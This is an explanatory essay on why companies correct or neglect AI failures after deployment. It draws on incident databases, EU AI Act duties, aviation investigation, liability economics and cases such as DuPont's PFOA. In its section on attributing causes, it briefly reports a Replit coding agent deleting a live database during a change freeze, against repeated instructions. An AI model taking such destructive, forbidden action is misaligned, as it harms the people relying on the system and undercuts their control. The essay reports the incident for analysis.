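# Commercial incentives and the correction of AI failures after deployment

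## What counts as correcting an AI failure

Iterative correction is the cycle of releasing a product, noticing a failure, finding its cause, changing the product and checking that the change worked. Commercial aviation became very safe in roughly this way, and many people expect AI to do the same. They argue that because no company can foresee in a laboratory everything that will go wrong once millions of people use an AI system, it should release the system, watch where it fails and fix the failures while they are still small.

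OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company's statement of principles from about March 2025, says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company believes that AI advances through a series of gradually more useful systems, so lessons from the current one help to make the next one safe. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that "we will learn quickly and course-correct". Altman also wrote that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and the 2025 statement allows for limiting a risky model to trusted users. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the statement tipped the company towards releasing models unless incontrovertible evidence showed an immediate danger.

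Some critics doubt that the cycle can work at all for AI far more capable than today's. Even for present systems, the claim assumes that someone is both able and willing to fix a failure, but the organisation able to fix it is sometimes not the one that wants it fixed.

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer is one that puts it to use on customers, patients, citizens or staff. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but if an insurance company runs a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model, the insurer is the deployer. The insurance example comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of cases in the AI Incident Database, which is a public collection of AI failures compiled mostly from news stories.

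A sound model can fail because of how a deployer uses it. Suppose a developer sells a model that summarises letters accurately. A housing office uses it to sort tenants' repair requests, but shows staff only the first line of each summary. One tenant writes that the heating has broken and, further down, that there is a newborn baby in the flat. The summary mentions the baby in its second line, so nobody sees it and the request waits a fortnight. The model did what its developer promised, and the fault lies in the office's screen, which only the office can change.

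Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for damage that a working system does in the wrong setting. Starbucks, for example, used software to match shifts to predicted store traffic. This saved the company money but left workers with short-notice schedules and hours that fluctuated from week to week. The software had no bug to fix, and Starbucks, which would have had to change it, was benefiting from it. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the database, Hoffmann linked 89 to errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI system. Many of the others involved misuse, poor human oversight or an unsuitable setting, problems that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

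### Five steps, and what can stop each

Iterative correction has five steps: notice, attribute, decide, change and verify. A failure can persist because any one of them did not happen.

Deployers notice a failure most easily when it harms a paying customer, who complains or leaves. Other people may have no way to make the deployer listen. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that people with disabilities received under Medicaid, the public health programme. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and Hoffmann recounts that it got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained throughout, yet neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

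Staff also miss failures when they look only at single decisions. A testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests in place of visa applicants, and over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. The overall flag rate was implausibly high, but evidently nobody checking individual recordings acted on it.

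After a failure is noticed, someone must work out what caused it. This is hard when the failure involves an AI agent, a program that acts through tools and with authority that a user has given it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about such systems. In one case, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and against repeated instructions. One could blame the model for ignoring the instructions, or the people who gave it credentials powerful enough to delete the database. The two diagnoses call for different fixes, possibly by different companies. The developer may know the model well but know little about the customer's set-up, while the deployer has the opposite problem. Other industries have formal methods for identifying causes. *Incident Analysis for AI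 Agents* (2025) cites aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System and notes that investigations that find root causes guide corrective action.

Incentives most directly affect a company's decision about how to respond to a failure, since it may know the cause and still leave it in place. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling dangerous failures of advanced models after release, lists what a developer could lose by restricting its own product: revenue during the outage, customers who move to a competitor, its reputation if the change breaks customers' software, and perhaps a lawsuit over broken contracts. The competitor that gains those customers may be less careful. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model prone to inventing facts, after three days. O'Brien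 and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, so the companies had less to lose by withdrawing them.

The same incentives affect how hard a company looks for failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that a company's written record of harm can be used against it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the result. The firms that understand AI failures best therefore have a reason not to document them. Many do keep complaints and bug reports, which serve part of the same purpose without being labelled as records of "harm". McGregor's account of companies' motives is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but the legal risk is real.

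A company may be willing to correct a failure but unable to do so. A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues limited their plan to models that people use through the developer's own service. According to Hoffmann, an effective fix for a security flaw may not exist, may cost too much or may open other weaknesses, and a defence against one attack often does not protect against similar ones.

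The remaining step, verification, is easy to skip because complaints may already have stopped. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies test a corrected model extensively before restoring full service, ideally with outside auditors, to confirm that the flaw is gone and to catch any new ones. Waiting for more public reports of failures is a poor substitute. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because it doesn't record how many agents are in use. They note a similar limit in NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, whose reports cannot establish total frequency or a stable trend. Reports about a product may fall because the fix worked, because journalists lost interest, or because the people it harmed gave up.

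### From a statement to a change of rules

Responses to a failure differ in how much they do to prevent another like it. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Response | What happens | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The company apologises, explains or denies | The whole problem |
| Patch | A change stops the reported symptom | The cause, and similar failures |
| Restriction of use | The company limits who may use the system, how much, or for what | The flaw, in every use still open |
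| Repair | A change removes the cause | Unrelated flaws, and any that the change introduced |
| Withdrawal | The company takes the system out of service | The same cause in its other systems |
| Change of rules | A law or binding standard covers every company | Whatever the rule omits or nobody enforces |

A stronger correction, such as withdrawing the product, is not always better. Withdrawal takes the system away from people it served well, and a company that withdraws a product without finding the cause of the failure may build the same fault into its successor.

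*Deployment corrections* covers the middle of this range, borrowing from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. In 2023, when most published work on the risks of advanced models concerned tests before release, O'Brien and colleagues set out five kinds of correction a developer could make afterwards. A developer can block certain users or admit only approved ones. It can limit how often people use the model, or cut back its features, for example by filtering dangerous answers or reducing how much text it can process at once. It can forbid particular uses, such as high-stakes ones. It can also shut the model down, which ranges from removing it from the market to destroying it. Having this many options was meant to make corrections less disruptive, since a developer could keep access open for a hospital or an energy company while restricting everyone else's.

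The European Union has since written part of this range into law. When a high-risk system does not comply with the AI Act, Article 20 requires its provider, usually its developer, to make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also investigate the causes if the system presents a risk. These duties are not yet in force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for one main group of high-risk systems.

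The amending law that brought the delay also added a rule in response to a known harm, and the rule applies even to companies that never had a scandal of their own. After the spread of "nudification" apps, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned AI systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which starts on 2 December 2026 according to AKOS, also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Providers of these systems are expected to correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

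Outsiders most easily confuse two responses, patches and repairs. A patch stops the reported symptom but leaves its cause in place, while a repair removes the cause, which also makes similar failures rarer. In the housing office, a patch would be a filter that sends any request containing the word "newborn" to the top of the pile. The next tenant, who depends on an electric breathing machine, would still wait as long as the first one did. Showing staff the whole summary would be a repair and would help both tenants. An observer can tell a patch from a repair only by testing cases that nobody has complained about yet.

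A quick response to a failure does not always correct it. O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which limits the damage from an incident, from remediation, which addresses its cause. If a developer catches a user designing a dangerous pathogen with its model, it can close the account in minutes. Changing the model so that it doesn't help the next user do the same takes experiments and time. Some methods also fix less than they appear to. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, teaches it to avoid dangerous answers but doesn't remove its ability to produce them. It is sensible to contain the damage first, but closing the account may also end the bad publicity, and with it much of the pressure to fix the model.

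### Aviation as the model

People who want AI failures to be corrected usually cite aviation as an example. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires states to investigate accidents. The sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an explainer from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The annex also requires investigators to be independent. The law article *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* credits the combination of this independence and the focus on prevention with giving investigators the chance to review crucial evidence. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, the investigating state then sends ICAO data in a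 common format, including the aircraft model, phase of flight and type of event. An airline can therefore learn from a competitor's crash.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor attributes part of the fall to the industry's shared record of incidents. Better safety systems and training also contributed, and the figure doesn't show how much of the fall is due to each.

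The database was meant to bring the same practice to AI, where companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them. McGregor intended it for working engineers and managers. Someone designing a recommender system for children, for instance, could look up the incident in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos and write the product's requirements with that failure in mind.

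McGregor modeled his database on aviation's archive, but he had no equivalent of aviation's investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the two most prominent public databases, McGregor's and AIAAIC, draw primarily on news and trade media, so they contain what journalists discovered and chose to report. Lessons are also harder to apply from one case to the next in AI than in aviation, because AI is used in many different settings while aircraft operate in a well-defined one. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but wrote in 2026 that after eight years this had not happened as intended.

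Article 73 of the AI Act is the nearest legal equivalent to aviation's compulsory reporting. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and two in the most widespread cases. The provider then investigates its own system, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

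## When a correction pays the company that makes it

The AI Act obliges companies to correct some failures, but in most cases a deployer decides for itself whether a correction is worth the money. Economists who study accidents and pollution model such a decision as a comparison. The company weighs the cost of preventing a harm against the penalty it expects if it lets the harm continue. For an AI system, a deployer gains by fixing a flaw when

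q(L + R) > K + G

Here q is the chance that someone traces the harm to the deployer. If that happens, the deployer pays a legal cost, L, and loses sales worth R. The fix costs K and ends any profit, G, that the flaw was bringing in. The left side is the expected cost of leaving the flaw alone, and the right side is the full cost of removing it.

Everyone else cares about the total harm, H. It does not appear in the inequality because the deployer pays for harm only when a court, a regulator or a customer makes it do so.

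### Three invented flaws

A furniture shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop does not offer. Legal claims and lost sales could cost the shop $5 million, and because customers post screenshots, the probability of that loss, q, is 0.9. The fix costs $1 million, and the error earns the shop nothing. The shop expects to lose $4.5 million if it does nothing, so it pays for the fix.

In a hypothetical case, an employer's screening software misreads foreign qualifications and, over several years, rejects capable applicants, who lose $50 million in earnings between them. Applicants cannot compare their refusals, so the chance that anyone discovers the error is only 2%. Discovery would cost the employer $20 million, so the expected cost of leaving the error in place is $400,000. Fixing it would cost $1 million, so the employer would expect to lose money by doing so, even though the fix would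 spare applicants the $50 million loss.

A video app recommends clips that keep teenagers watching past midnight, and the extra viewing earns $30 million from advertising. Parents or regulators have a 30% chance of proving that the recommendations cause this, which would cost the company $40 million, so the expected cost is $12 million. Removing the flaw would cost $1 million in engineering and lose the $30 million in advertising, so the company leaves it in place.

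| Flaw | Cost of leaving it, q(L + R) | Cost of fixing it, K + G | Decision | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's false refunds | $4.5m | $1m | Fix | q below 0.2 |
| Screening error | $0.4m | $1m | Leave | q above 0.05 |
| Late-night recommendations | $12m | $31m | Leave | q above 0.775, or L + R above about $103m |

A slightly higher chance of discovery would change the employer's decision, and one outside audit might raise it enough. The video company's decision would change only if exposure were nearly certain or penalties were more than two and a half times as large.

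A patch can cost a company less than a repair, even when it leaves the fault in place. Suppose the furniture shop could spend $0.1 million on a filter that blocks the reported wording, leaving a 10% chance that a similar error costs it $5 million later. The patch then has an expected cost of $0.6 million, compared with $1 million for a repair, but customers will sometimes encounter the same fault in different wording.

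### Harm that falls on other people

The applicants' lost earnings are an external harm, one that falls on people other than the deployer and its paying customers. Economists expect businesses to neglect such harm unless something makes them bear the cost. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) quantitatively analyzes one real decision, using thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont.

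DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon. By 1984 it knew that the chemical was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood, and it had just found PFOA in drinking water near its West Virginia plant. Executives considered ending its use, or continuing but incinerating the waste. Instead they carried on as before and more than doubled production.

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in 1984 terms. Shapira and Zingales estimate the damage to health at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearest, so the incinerator was plainly worth building for society. DuPont had less at stake, because although it eventually paid around $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health monitoring, the largest payment, $670 million, came only in 2017. At 1984's interest rate of 9.8%,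 a company could have covered that payment by setting aside about $31 million in 1984. All the payments together were worth about $100 million in 1984, so building the incinerator made financial sense for DuPont only if it put the chance of being punished above roughly 19%.

The true chance was probably lower. The victims' case depended on a lawyer who had made his career defending chemical companies, on careless emails by DuPont insiders, and on a new West Virginia doctrine that let exposed people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which established the links to disease. If each of these four events had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was 6.25%.

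Shapira and Zingales cannot tell what probability the executives had in mind, and the documents record real scientific uncertainty. The 19% threshold leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. Adding $100 million for that damage would lower the threshold to about 9%, still above 6.25%. The case cannot show how common such decisions are, but DuPont was a rich, admired company with a reputation to protect, the kind that theory suggests would behave well.

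Companies can also lower q themselves. DuPont numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on PFOA, collected them for shredding, and held workshops on what employees should not write down. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". McGregor warns of the same incentive in AI, where written records of harm can become evidence in court. This incentive also means that heavier penalties can backfire, because they make hiding the evidence more valuable. Shapira and Zingales therefore prefer measures that reveal information, such as letting insiders sue polluters on the public's behalf and share in the proceeds.

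*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found a similar gap in what companies tell investors about AI. It compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered system failures far more often than wider social harms, and they caught up with the incidents only where someone could hold the company to account. The study does not establish whether the incidents missing from the filings cost the companies nothing or created financial risks that they failed to disclose.

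### Quality that buyers cannot judge

Even when the victims are paying customers, R stays small if they can't tell that anything went wrong. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) named products whose failures customers can't detect "credence goods". *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts them with clothes, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge after drinking. An operation can be a credence good, because a patient who recovers may never learn whether it was necessary.

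The seller has an advantage because it both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, collect evidence that sellers use this advantage. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. In Athens, taxi drivers took passengers on significantly longer detours if they seemed not to know the best route.

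Competition does not reliably prevent repair fraud. Chiu and Karni model two rival repair shops and prove that the market has no equilibrium without fraud, although their model leaves out reputation. They summarize *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) as showing that competition can eliminate fraud under narrow conditions: customers are alike, a second opinion costs too much to be worth seeking, and customers can verify which service they received.

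People cannot easily judge the quality of much of the work they ask AI to do. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule can tell whether the answer is clear, but often not whether it is right. When a developer announces that it has found and fixed a flaw, customers usually have to trust its account of what went wrong and its claim that the fix works.

Legal liability helps with only part of the problem. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) points out that it is often impossible to prove that an expert acted fraudulently or negligently. Even a rule that works perfectly can leave customers open to overcharging. In simulations for *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played both experts and customers, and a rule forced the experts to solve each customer's problem. Every customer was then willing to approach an expert, but the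 experts overcharged them unless the researchers had told the experts to care about unequal outcomes. Customers could check that their problem was solved but not whether they had paid for more than they needed, and the rule protected them only on the first.

### Courts, and firms that cannot pay

In principle, the law could make a company's interests match everyone else's. If courts always identified the company responsible and charged it for the whole harm, q would be 1 and L would equal H. The company would then fix every flaw whose harm exceeded K + G.

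*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that liability gives some firms too little reason to prevent harm, even if courts always hold them liable, because they cannot pay more than they own. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

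In Shavell's model, x is what a firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and ℓ is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A firm that is indifferent to risk and has assets y, smaller than ℓ, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none.

A hypothetical start-up has $11 million in assets and an AI system with a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm. A $1 million fix would cut the chance to 2%, which reduces the expected harm by $4 million. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, but the start-up can pay no more than its $11 million in assets. The fix therefore lowers its expected payment only from $1.1 million to $0.22 million, a saving of $0.88 million, so it leaves the flaw in place. Under a negligence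 rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing. If a court would count the fix as proper care, making it saves the start-up the whole $1.1 million, which is more than the fix costs. Shavell proved that negligence rules give firms this stronger incentive in general, although a firm with few enough assets will ignore them too.

Insurance could cover the shortfall, but the firms that most need it have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets, but such requirements can shut out small firms whose products would be worth having. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe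 how careful a firm is, and to weaken it when they cannot. Insurers can check that a plant has a safety device more easily than they can judge how well it trains its operators, and the quality of a company's AI testing is probably hard to judge too.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for distinguishing firms that cannot pay from firms that nobody identifies. Compulsory insurance would help the start-up's victims but do little for the rejected applicants, whose employer has plenty of money but a 98% chance of escaping notice.

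### What managers can measure

The inequality treats a company as a single decision-maker, but its employees find and fix the flaws, and their pay and promotion depend partly on what managers can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. Suppose the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured output on each task. If nobody can measure quality, any bonus for quantity draws effort away from quality.

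Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when it can measure part of the work well.

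This result applies directly to patches. If a company rewards engineers for closing complaints, a patch earns them the same reward as a repair and takes less time. A repair prevents more failures, but nobody counts failures that never happen. Managers can also read engineering costs and lost revenue from the accounts, but they have to guess the expected penalty for leaving a flaw. They may therefore give K and G too much weight.

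One remedy in the model is to give tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A safety team with no sales or growth target follows this design. Another remedy is to reduce the rewards for whatever competes with the neglected task.

### Whether recalls change conduct

Carmakers, drug companies and food producers have recalled products for decades, and investors' reactions give a rough idea of how much these failures cost. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that shareholders in car and drug companies lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls, by one account twelve times as much. The excess suggests a large R. Other estimates for cars are much smaller. In one set of recalls, share prices recovered most of their loss about a week later. Lasting losses occurred mainly in 1977–78, when regulators were enforcing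 the rules vigorously, and at Chrysler, a vulnerable company.

Pozo and Schroeder (2015) report that American companies recalled meat and poultry almost 1,300 times between 1994 and 2013, and that nearly three-quarters of these recalls were in the most serious class. According to Food Safety News' *Study five major factors impact economic costs of meat poultry recalls* (2015), shareholders' losses depended most on how serious the health risk seemed. Larger recalls cost more, but big companies with many products absorbed the cost better, while a smaller firm that relied on the recalled product could go bankrupt. By the same reasoning, a scandal over one AI feature should worry a start-up more than a company with a dozen other businesses.

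AI failures can be expensive. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of language-model failures, found damage to the deployer's reputation in almost 90% of incidents. In about a fifth of those, the consequences were severe, and the deployer often took the system offline. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a promotional video showed its chatbot Bard making a factual error. Because *RealHarm* includes only publicly reported failures, it gives a fair picture of the damage to a company when a failure becomes public, but it doesn't reliably show how often a company should expect such damage.

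Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, tested whether recalls lead companies to make safer products, which a fall in the share price does not prove. They studied 27 makes of car sold in the United States between 1995 and 2011, comparing the size of each make's recalls with its reliability a year later and with injuries and further recalls the year after that. Larger recalls led to higher reliability, fewer injuries and fewer further recalls. Reliability rose across a make's new models, including those not recalled, which suggests that carmakers were fixing underlying causes as well as the recalled cars. Makes whose models shared more parts and factories improved more.

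The improvement was small, however. When a make's recalls grew by the equivalent of a full year's sales, injuries from vehicle faults later fell by about 0.9 per million vehicles sold, compared with an average of about 70. Carmakers also had a regulator that collected defect reports and could press for a recall, and some resisted it. Kalaignanam and colleagues cite a 1983 newspaper report that General Motors had tried to avoid a recall by persuading the government that a car losing its rear wheel and axle was not dangerous. Most AI deployers face no comparable regulator, so car recalls probably show how the incentive to correct works under fairly favourable conditions.

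### Staff, mission and long-run reputation

Many people would object that this picture is too cynical. Engineers may refuse to work on a harmful product, founders may care about more than profit, and a company that plans to exist in thirty years has a name to protect. The inequality can accommodate all of these:

q(L + R) + S + wH > K + G

S is what the company would lose if staff resigned or stopped cooperating over the flaw. The weight w is the value, in dollars, that its leaders place on preventing a dollar of harm to other people. A company that cares only about money has a w of zero.

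Staff can matter a great deal because they often know about a flaw long before outsiders do, so S does not depend on the small chance of public discovery. An employee who talks to a journalist also raises q. At DuPont, however, the medical and legal departments favoured halting the use of PFOA, and the business executives overruled them. The company moved female workers out of the PFOA unit after learning of possible birth defects, but did not warn the neighbours. Staff values change the outcome only if the people who hold them can stop a product or are prepared to leave or speak out.

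A sincere mission matters most when the fix is cheap. The employer with the faulty screening software would correct it if w were above 0.012, that is, if it valued a dollar of the applicants' losses at little more than a cent. If the video app also did $50 million of harm, its owners would give up the profit only if w were above 0.38. Leaders must also know about the harm. A well-meaning employer that never tests its software will leave the error in place because it doesn't know that the error does $50 million of harm. Even when the threshold is low, a company may not act. With a 6.25% chance of paying $100 million, a w of about 0.034 would have justified DuPont's incinerator, assuming the executives could have foreseen the damage that researchers later estimated.

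Long-run reputation makes R larger. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analysed markets in which no court enforces promises and buyers can only threaten to buy elsewhere. The threat can be strong because a seller could lose years of sales. Customers who bring in $2 million of profit a year are worth $20 million to a company that discounts the future at 10%. But buyers have to notice the bad quality first. In experiments reported by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the hope of repeat purchases did not give sellers enough reason to supply good quality, but requiring truthful advertising or labelling did.

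A good reputation can weaken a company's incentive to improve. Kalaignanam and colleagues found that brands with a higher reputation for quality improved less after recalls, perhaps because customers dismissed the recall as a fluke. The threat to a company's reputation, even if very large, is also a weaker incentive when a flaw is hidden and unlikely to be discovered. DuPont executives expected PFOA to damage the company's image if the story came out, but by the time it did, those who had made the 1984 decision had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the press.

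### What the theory predicts for AI

If the inequality is roughly right, deployers are likely to quickly correct failures that customers can see and that earn no money, as Microsoft did when it withdrew Tay within a day. Hidden harm to outsiders is likely to last until a lawsuit, an audit or a journalist raises q. The timing of the correction would then depend on when the harm was exposed, however long ago it began. The errors in Arkansas's home-care algorithm fit this pattern.

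Profitable flaws are likely to be the hardest to correct, and some are likely to persist even after they become public. Once a scandal breaks, the company can no longer avoid the penalties for what it has already done, so it compares the profit from continuing with the further penalties it expects. It may settle for a narrow change that keeps most of the profit. Where nobody tests for similar failures, companies are likely to patch the reported failure more often than they fix the underlying cause. These incentives can change, since more capable AI could increase the profit from a flaw or make the harm harder to trace.

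The theory also predicts that among failures that are equally visible and equally profitable to fix, the amount of harm to outsiders should make little difference to how fast companies act, unless the law or their own values make them care about it. A steady record of companies looking for hidden flaws that hurt only outsiders, and fixing them at real expense before anyone complained, would be evidence against the theory. Incident databases are a poor place to look for such a record because they miss flaws that companies quietly fixed and flaws that nobody traced.

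## What large collections of AI incidents show about company responses

Incident databases record much of what happened after a failure became public. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, which volunteers compile mostly from news reports. The researchers recorded how companies, regulators, victims and others responded. One incident could have several responses or none.

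| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Who acted most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | Regulators and government bodies (220) |
| Legal action | 176 | 16.6% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | AI companies (97) |
| Penalty | 114 | 10.8% | Regulators and government bodies (101) |
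| Design change | 112 | 10.6% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | Regulators and government bodies (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | AI companies (53) |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% | AI companies (39) |

AI companies made statements more than four times as often as they changed a design, and in many incidents a statement was the only public response. Some statements accepted blame and others denied it. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline acknowledged the problem and promised to update the system. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

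Regulators and other public bodies imposed 101 of the 114 penalties, usually under existing laws, such as privacy laws. The FTC, for example, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Companies rarely punished anyone themselves, though a German magazine dismissed its editor-in-chief for publishing an AI-generated fake interview. Compensation was rarer than penalties and could be small. A Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational damage caused by its autocomplete suggestions.

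Removing harmful content or recalling a product can stop a particular harm quickly, but Xiao and colleagues warn that similar harms may recur because a removal leaves the underlying design unchanged. Many removals are therefore patches, while a design change is more likely to be a repair. LinkedIn, for instance, used more diverse data to try to reduce gender bias in an algorithm that predicted names. The study counted changes that companies or journalists had described and did not test whether they worked, so its 10.6% figure is not a rate of repair.

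The study's totals also depend on how it classifies removals. Xiao and colleagues reported that 15% of incidents led to some remedy for past harm and 28% to reform that might prevent future harm. Their table of categories lists removals under reform, but their text discusses them under remedy. The 28% must include removals, because design changes, discontinuations and changes of law or policy cover at most 238 incidents, or 22%. If removals counted as remedy instead, reform would fall to 22% or less and remedy could rise to about 26%, so the counts for single responses are safer to use.

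### How accurate the counts are

The researchers first read the incidents themselves and used 200 of them to define the ten responses. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then did the final coding. It extracted actions from each incident's summary and linked articles, marked which responses had occurred, and quoted evidence for each. On a sample that people had also coded, it was 87% accurate on actions and 79% accurate on who had taken them.

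These scores are less reassuring for rare responses. For each response, the sample had 10 incidents with it and 10 without, but most responses are far rarer in the full collection. The model scored 80% on design changes. It would get that score if it missed four in ten real changes and invented none, and the true share would then be nearly 18% rather than the reported 10.6%. False positives would make the true share lower than reported. A model that found every real change but wrongly marked one in ten of the other incidents would score 95% on the sample, yet nearly all the design changes it reported in the full collection would be false. Such an extreme error is unlikely because the model had to quote evidence, but the 10.6% figure could still be several points too high or too low.

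An earlier screening by hand produced more favourable results. The researchers judged that 671 of the 1,060 incidents (63%) had led to a tangible outcome beyond words, a broad category that included consequential investigations and staff changes as well as refunds and redesigned products. Publicity often led to action of some kind, but seldom to a reported change in the AI system.

All these failures had already become public, so a low chance of discovery cannot explain why companies reported so few design changes. The cost of making changes, or the profit from leaving the system alone, may explain some of the inaction. In other incidents, such as deepfakes from unknown sources, it may have been unclear which company should change anything.

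### Few companies explain what went wrong

The AI Incident Database has tried to collect explanations from companies. In 2023 its editors began tagging reports as "responses" if they contained an official public response from an organisation allegedly responsible for the AI system. Richards, Benn and Zilka studied these tags for *From Incidents to Insights*, using a March 2025 copy of the database with 4,743 reports on 962 incidents. Only 48 of these incidents had a tagged response.

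Those 48 incidents had 163 tagged reports, but only five were official statements that a company made on its own initiative. The paper gives the total number of tagged reports as 64 in one place and 163 in another. The larger number fits its finding that 97% of tagged reports did not meet the database's definition of a response, since 158 out of 163 is 97%, while 59 out of 64 is 92%.

The official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, Google's statement about its Gemini image generator, and a report from the company behind a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn and improve. According to Richards and colleagues, they did not say what they were learning or what they would do differently, which left other developers with little to use.

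Many of the other tagged reports described the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators. Some quoted a company's reply to a journalist, which often blamed someone else. When Sports Illustrated was accused of publishing articles under fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured it that humans wrote them.

Responses seem to be less common when the organisation that built and ran the system is known. A single known organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody could identify either party made up 9.4% of the database, but 29% of the incidents with responses.

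This comparison is misleading because an unidentified developer cannot issue an official response. For incidents with unidentified developers, the tags recorded what other people did. Among the remaining 34 incidents with responses, about 16 (47%) had the same organisation as developer and deployer. The equivalent share for the whole database is about 50%, so the difference almost disappears.

The study shows that being identifiable was not enough to make a company explain itself. Both developer and deployer were known in about 690 incidents, and at most 34 of these had any tagged response. Tagging started late, which explains part of this low number, but only 5.8% of incidents added after it began had a response.

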